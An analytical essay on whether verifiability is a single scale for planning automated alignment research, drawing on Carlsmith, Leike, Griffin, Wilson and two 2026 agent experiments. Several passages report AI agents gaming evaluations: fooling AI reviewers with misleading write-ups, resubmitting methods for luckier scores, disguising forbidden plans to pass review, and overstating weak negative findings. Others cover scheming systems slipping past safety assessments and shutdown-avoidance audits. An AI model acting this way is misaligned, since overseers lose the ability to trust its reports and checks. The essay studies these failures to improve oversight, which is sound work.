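Many of these plans concern alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith fears that AI will speed up the development of more powerful systems while making them safe still depends on slow, scarce human labor. He therefore wants AI to do alignment research too. He is most optimistic about the parts that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and hopes these will help work out how to evaluate the rest.

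That supports the first premise, but Carlsmith doesn't use a single score. Neither does *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to correct faults in other models. The paper gives three separate reasons for choosing this task: public benchmarks can measure success, a shortage of researchers' time slows progress, and the work is comparatively safe to automate. The argument therefore applies mainly to people who loosely call work "verifiable" or "unverifiable".

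Talking loosely about verifiability as one scale can still lead to bad inferences. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the suggestion that training AI on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will eventually make it good at the others. Models' success at writing, a fuzzy task, seems to support this, but it is weak evidence about work that people judge badly, such as deciding whether an AI system is safe. People are good at judging writing, so developers can train models on their verdicts. Someone who puts both tasks at the bottom of one scale could easily miss this difference.

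### Six weaknesses and their remedies

The second premise is the easiest to support, because the usual remedy for each weakness leaves something unfixed.

| Weakness | Usual remedy | What the remedy can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Pay for more checks, or have AI do some of them | Waiting time, and faults that the check always misses |
| Delay | Use an early sign of the result, or test on past cases | Early signs that mislead, and a future unlike the past |
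| Unsoundness | Add tests, hide them, or use a stricter checker | A criterion that leaves out what people want |
| Low fidelity | Have experts revise the criterion and add different measures | Problems that nobody has thought of |
| Disagreement | Clarify the criterion, or add judges and let them confer | Errors that all the judges share |
| Unsafe checking | Test in a simulation, in isolation or on a weaker system | Differences between the test and real use |

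When checking a result would be slow or unsafe, the remedy is to measure a substitute, which usually reduces fidelity. Diet researchers, for example, measure weight instead of waiting to see who develops heart disease.

Some remedies help with several weaknesses at once. A flight simulator lets pilots practise for an engine failure safely and without waiting for one to happen, but it can prepare them only for the failures its designers included. This is consistent with the second premise, which requires only that no single remedy works for every weakness.

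AI reviewers are an example of a remedy that may not fit the weakness. They make each verdict much cheaper, which helps if cost is the only problem. But in Redwood Research's account, based mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that another AI had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could also look better than honest ones. Adding more such reviewers would not make the verdicts more reliable.

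The researcher thinks there is about a 70% chance that such problems will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. But he thinks similar problems are very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't check the work.

### An older case with two axes

Managers of public agencies have long faced a similar problem. In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

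| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | A tax office |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | A police force on patrol |

Officers can inspect every detail of a soldier's training in peacetime, but only a war would show whether the training works. Once a war starts, commanders soon learn who won a battle, though they can't watch what each soldier does during it.

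Suppose an agency gets one point for visible work and one for visible results. Procedural and craft agencies would both score 1, yet they need opposite kinds of management. The head of a procedural agency has little choice but to write detailed rules and check that staff follow them, while the head of a craft agency can let staff choose their methods and judge them by their results. A manager who knew only the score couldn't choose between these approaches. According to the third premise, the same is true of verifiability.

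Wilson's axes are about supervising people and leave out several dimensions of a check, such as cost and soundness. But much of alignment research resembles his peacetime army, because people can read the papers, inspect the code and rerun the experiments, but they can't observe how a much more powerful system would behave if they released it.

### When the direct test could be catastrophic

Researchers can't safely observe whether safety research has worked, because finding out might cause the disaster that the research is meant to prevent. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute makes this point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, where he describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to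 people.

In real use, the most informative test of a dangerous system is also the one most likely to do harm. Suppose a team wants to know whether a system causes a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without a catastrophe is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record over 3,000 tasks would therefore be good evidence that the rate is lower, but only because a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have had a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. In a sealed simulation, the team could record the failure and start again, but in real use the failure would do harm.

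The safety of a check is separate from its delay and cost. A direct test of a dangerous system might produce a clear result within an hour, take almost no labour, and still be unsafe. Faster computers and larger budgets would not make the test safer.

Griffin compares alignment research with research that makes AI more capable. A company that wants AI to do profitable work can try it out, see what it earns and adjust. The more direct tests carry more financial and legal risk, but even an irresponsible company would probably survive several failures and learn from each. Alignment researchers can't learn this way from releasing a misaligned superintelligence, because nobody could retrain it after a catastrophe. Griffin claims only that it is safe to get feedback on AI's capabilities, not that it is safe to make AI more capable. If the difference in feedback persists, AI could speed up capabilities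 research much more than alignment research, which might then come too late even if the alignment problem is solvable.

The answer depends mainly on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with fairly safe and fairly direct feedback. Experiments on today's models are safe enough, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods tested on systems weaker than people may not work on stronger ones.

### Errors that add up unnoticed

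Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps decide whether the next is safe. Researchers combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even AI that isn't trying to sabotage the research could produce convincing assessments that are badly wrong.

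Individual studies may contain errors that reviewers miss. Training on human approval teaches AI to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. AI may also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file *scheming_test.py*, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A large number of AI-written papers would leave reviewers less time for each, and some arguments may be too hard for any human to follow.

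The assessment can also go wrong when every study is sound given its assumptions. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system isn't scheming. A safe system would always get this result, and a scheming one would get it from any given study 20% of the time. If the studies' errors are independent, a scheming system has only a 1 in 10 million chance of passing all ten. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and would clear any system if it were false. The scheming system's chance of passing all ten is then about 5%.

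If the planners began by putting the chance that the system was scheming at 10%, the ten papers should lower it to about 1 in 180. Planners who treated the papers as independent would wrongly lower it to about 1 in 90 million. Ninety more papers that relied on the same assumption would barely lower the 1 in 180 figure.

AI makes this problem worse because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share the same blind spots. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose a false assumption, but here the assessment may lead a company to release the system before anyone finds the error.

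Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward, both with open problems. Developers could train AI on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but they need some way to grade the harder tasks to confirm that it has. Or they could use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for example through debate between AI systems. Such methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of those still need difficult judgements, and no existing method reliably combines uncertain answers whose errors are related.

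### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he separates kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a clear metric improves. In "normal science", which for him includes biology, physics, mathematics and much of alignment research, they judge experiments, predictions and proofs by well-established methods. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they can do little more than think and argue before reaching a verdict. He considers humanity's record of evaluating normal science fairly strong and its record with conceptual research weak.

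This single scale with three levels works well as a rough guide, but conceptual research includes questions that are hard to verify for different reasons. Forecasts are hard to verify mainly because their outcomes aren't known until later, whereas many philosophical questions have no answer that experts will ever agree on.

Carlsmith's ideas for testing oversight methods differ accordingly. For forecasting, he suggests backtesting on events withheld from a model's training data. For philosophy, he suggests using narrow questions on which experts agree, or planting subtle mistakes in arguments and seeing whether AI can help people find them. Backtesting wouldn't settle a dispute about ethics, which supports the second premise. A planner who knew only that both fields were "conceptual" wouldn't know which test to use, which supports the third.

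The three levels also leave out the harm that a wrong verdict can do, which Carlsmith discusses separately. Developers can try again if a flawed idea for making AI more capable ruins a training run, but they may be unable to correct a flaw in the evidence that a powerful system is safe. Two studies could therefore both count as normal science but need very different amounts of caution.

### Leike's case for optimism

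Jan Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Leike works at Anthropic, which measures alignment by automated auditing. One AI puts a model in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another grades the model's behavior. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

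He thinks humans need to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do it, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. Because this AI would be at roughly human level, they could still read and understand its work.

Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. But he argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. For example, when they train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, they measure how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability the method recovers. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model could score 80% but scores 75% after this training, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

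Where nobody can measure good judgement, he suggests letting AI try many ideas, keeping the interesting results and replicating them many times. Replication is a good way to weed out results that arose by chance, but it does little to expose a mistaken assumption that the models share, because models with the same training may repeat the same mistake every time.

A critic raised this problem in reply to Leike's post, arguing that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one family of models would lose that protection. The critic added that fuzzy judgements occur throughout research, including in choosing what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate and check them. These judgements may also get worse as models move beyond work that humans have demonstrated.

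Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and adjust the instructions. He thought most of the small judgements didn't matter much, although he called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of the plan. On the last point, he replied that a human-level AI doesn't need to go far beyond human examples, and that developers can collect such examples from alignment researchers.

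These replies are convincing for errors that a human expert would recognise, but they offer less for the errors that experts miss, which are the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Leike's metrics make checks faster and less expensive, but they can't show whether a good score means a more powerful system would be safe. The two sides disagree mostly about how long people will be able to tell good alignment research from bad, and whether that will be long enough.

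### Two experiments with the same model

Two studies from the summer of 2026 give some evidence. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher, so a difference in models can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw how it scored on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero overall, compared with 53%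 under an ordinary average.

The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had worked on. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the variety of measures seems to have mattered. This fits the table's remedy for low fidelity.

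The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. But the humans couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer.

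In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more open-ended task. The agents had to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model has learned to expect. For each question, agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

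They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and wrote up negative findings that the evidence didn't support. They also spent less than half of the money for model use. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

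Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers were known sceptics about runaway AI progress, which they disclose as a possible bias. Newer models may do better. But the papers' faults were serious enough that the grading method probably didn't determine the outcome.

On the whole, this contrast supports the single scale, since the same model did well with an automatic score and badly without one. But the scale doesn't explain the failure, because the agents had reviews to learn from. AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Harsher reviews might have helped, since the AI reviewers mostly called the papers near misses, but the agents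 also had to learn how to respond to a rejection.

The experiment can't show how good the AI reviewers were, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Neither study provides much evidence about cases where checking is unsafe, because a bad conference paper harms nobody and neither does a failed training method on a small model. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warn that new or rare faults may have no benchmark. Their results are good evidence that AI can help correct known faults, but much weaker evidence that it could judge whether an unfamiliar system is safe.

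### What formal mathematics can test

Researchers want to know now whether people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't. The non-expert oversees the AI, and the expert's answer shows whether the oversight worked. Formal mathematics suits this design well, because Lean can take the expert's place.

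Suppose researchers collect 400 mathematical statements, half with a Lean proof and half with a Lean disproof. They ask students who can't settle the statements themselves to say which are true. The students work alone on 200 statements chosen at random. For the other 200, they watch two AI systems argue for opposite answers before answering. If the students are right 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time after a debate, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers can grade every answer the same day.

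Mathematics is useful here because Lean's grading is sound and immediate, which isolates the gap in ability. If the students still accept false statements, the cause must be either the students or the debate.

Success in the experiment would leave several weaknesses untested. The students have all the evidence they need at once, so the experiment doesn't test delay. They judge a statement that someone else has chosen, so it doesn't test whether the statement captures what people wanted. And they can approve false statements without hurting anyone, so it doesn't test cases where checking is unsafe.

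Answers are also unusually easy to combine in mathematics, because a proof is valid if every step is valid. A safety assessment combines uncertain findings that may share an assumption, as in the example of the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate was designed for deductive arguments, whose parts combine simply. A method could therefore work very well on theorems and still produce overconfident safety assessments.

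An oversight method's failure in mathematics might be more informative than its success. If people can't oversee a stronger system when every question has a definite answer, they will probably also struggle when the answers are uncertain. This isn't guaranteed, because a method may work better on ordinary arguments than on proofs.

Researchers can add some of the missing weaknesses one at a time. To test fidelity, they could include subtly misstated theorems, like the easy version of Erdős problem 124, and ask overseers to find the errors. To test delay, they could use past events that the AI hasn't seen. Unsafe checking is the hardest to reproduce. An experiment could end the first time an overseer approves a false answer, so that nobody learns from mistakes, but it would still lack real stakes. A planner who thinks of mathematics simply as the most verifiable domain might treat success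 there as the strongest possible evidence, when it is strong evidence about only one of the problems.

### When one scale is enough

A planner with a thousand tasks to consider can use the single scale as a first sort. It separates tasks with a reliable automatic check from those without one, and the two experiments suggest that this difference matters. This objection bears on the first premise, because it assumes that planners use the score to decide what to examine first and decide what to trust later. The main risk is that planners never go on to examine the tasks with high scores. For example, a safety benchmark might give instant and consistent results but measure only how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

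The weakest dimension may also be all a planner needs to know. If directly testing a system could kill people, it matters little that the test is fast and inexpensive, and the weakest-link rule correctly rules it out. This bears on the second premise, because a planner who rejects a check doesn't need a remedy. It also bears on the third if the planner records which dimension is weakest. But someone who wants to improve the check needs to know about the other dimensions. A safety assessment may be equally weak on fidelity and on safety of checking, in which case fixing only one leaves its lowest rating unchanged.

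Using many dimensions could also stall a decision. With eight dimensions, one check seldom beats another on all of them, and a committee could argue indefinitely about how to weight them while a competitor releases its system. All three premises could be true, and a crude scale might still lead to better decisions than an elaborate one that nobody finishes applying.

However, planners rarely have to rank whole domains. They usually have to decide whether one check is good enough for one purpose, and they can do that without a single scale by setting a minimum on each dimension. A strength on one dimension then can't make up for a failure on another, just as pilots don't let extra fuel make up for a faulty rudder. Separate minimums also show where a check falls short. Planners would still have to agree on the minimums, which is likely to be hardest for safety of checking, where they can't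 learn the right level by trial and error.
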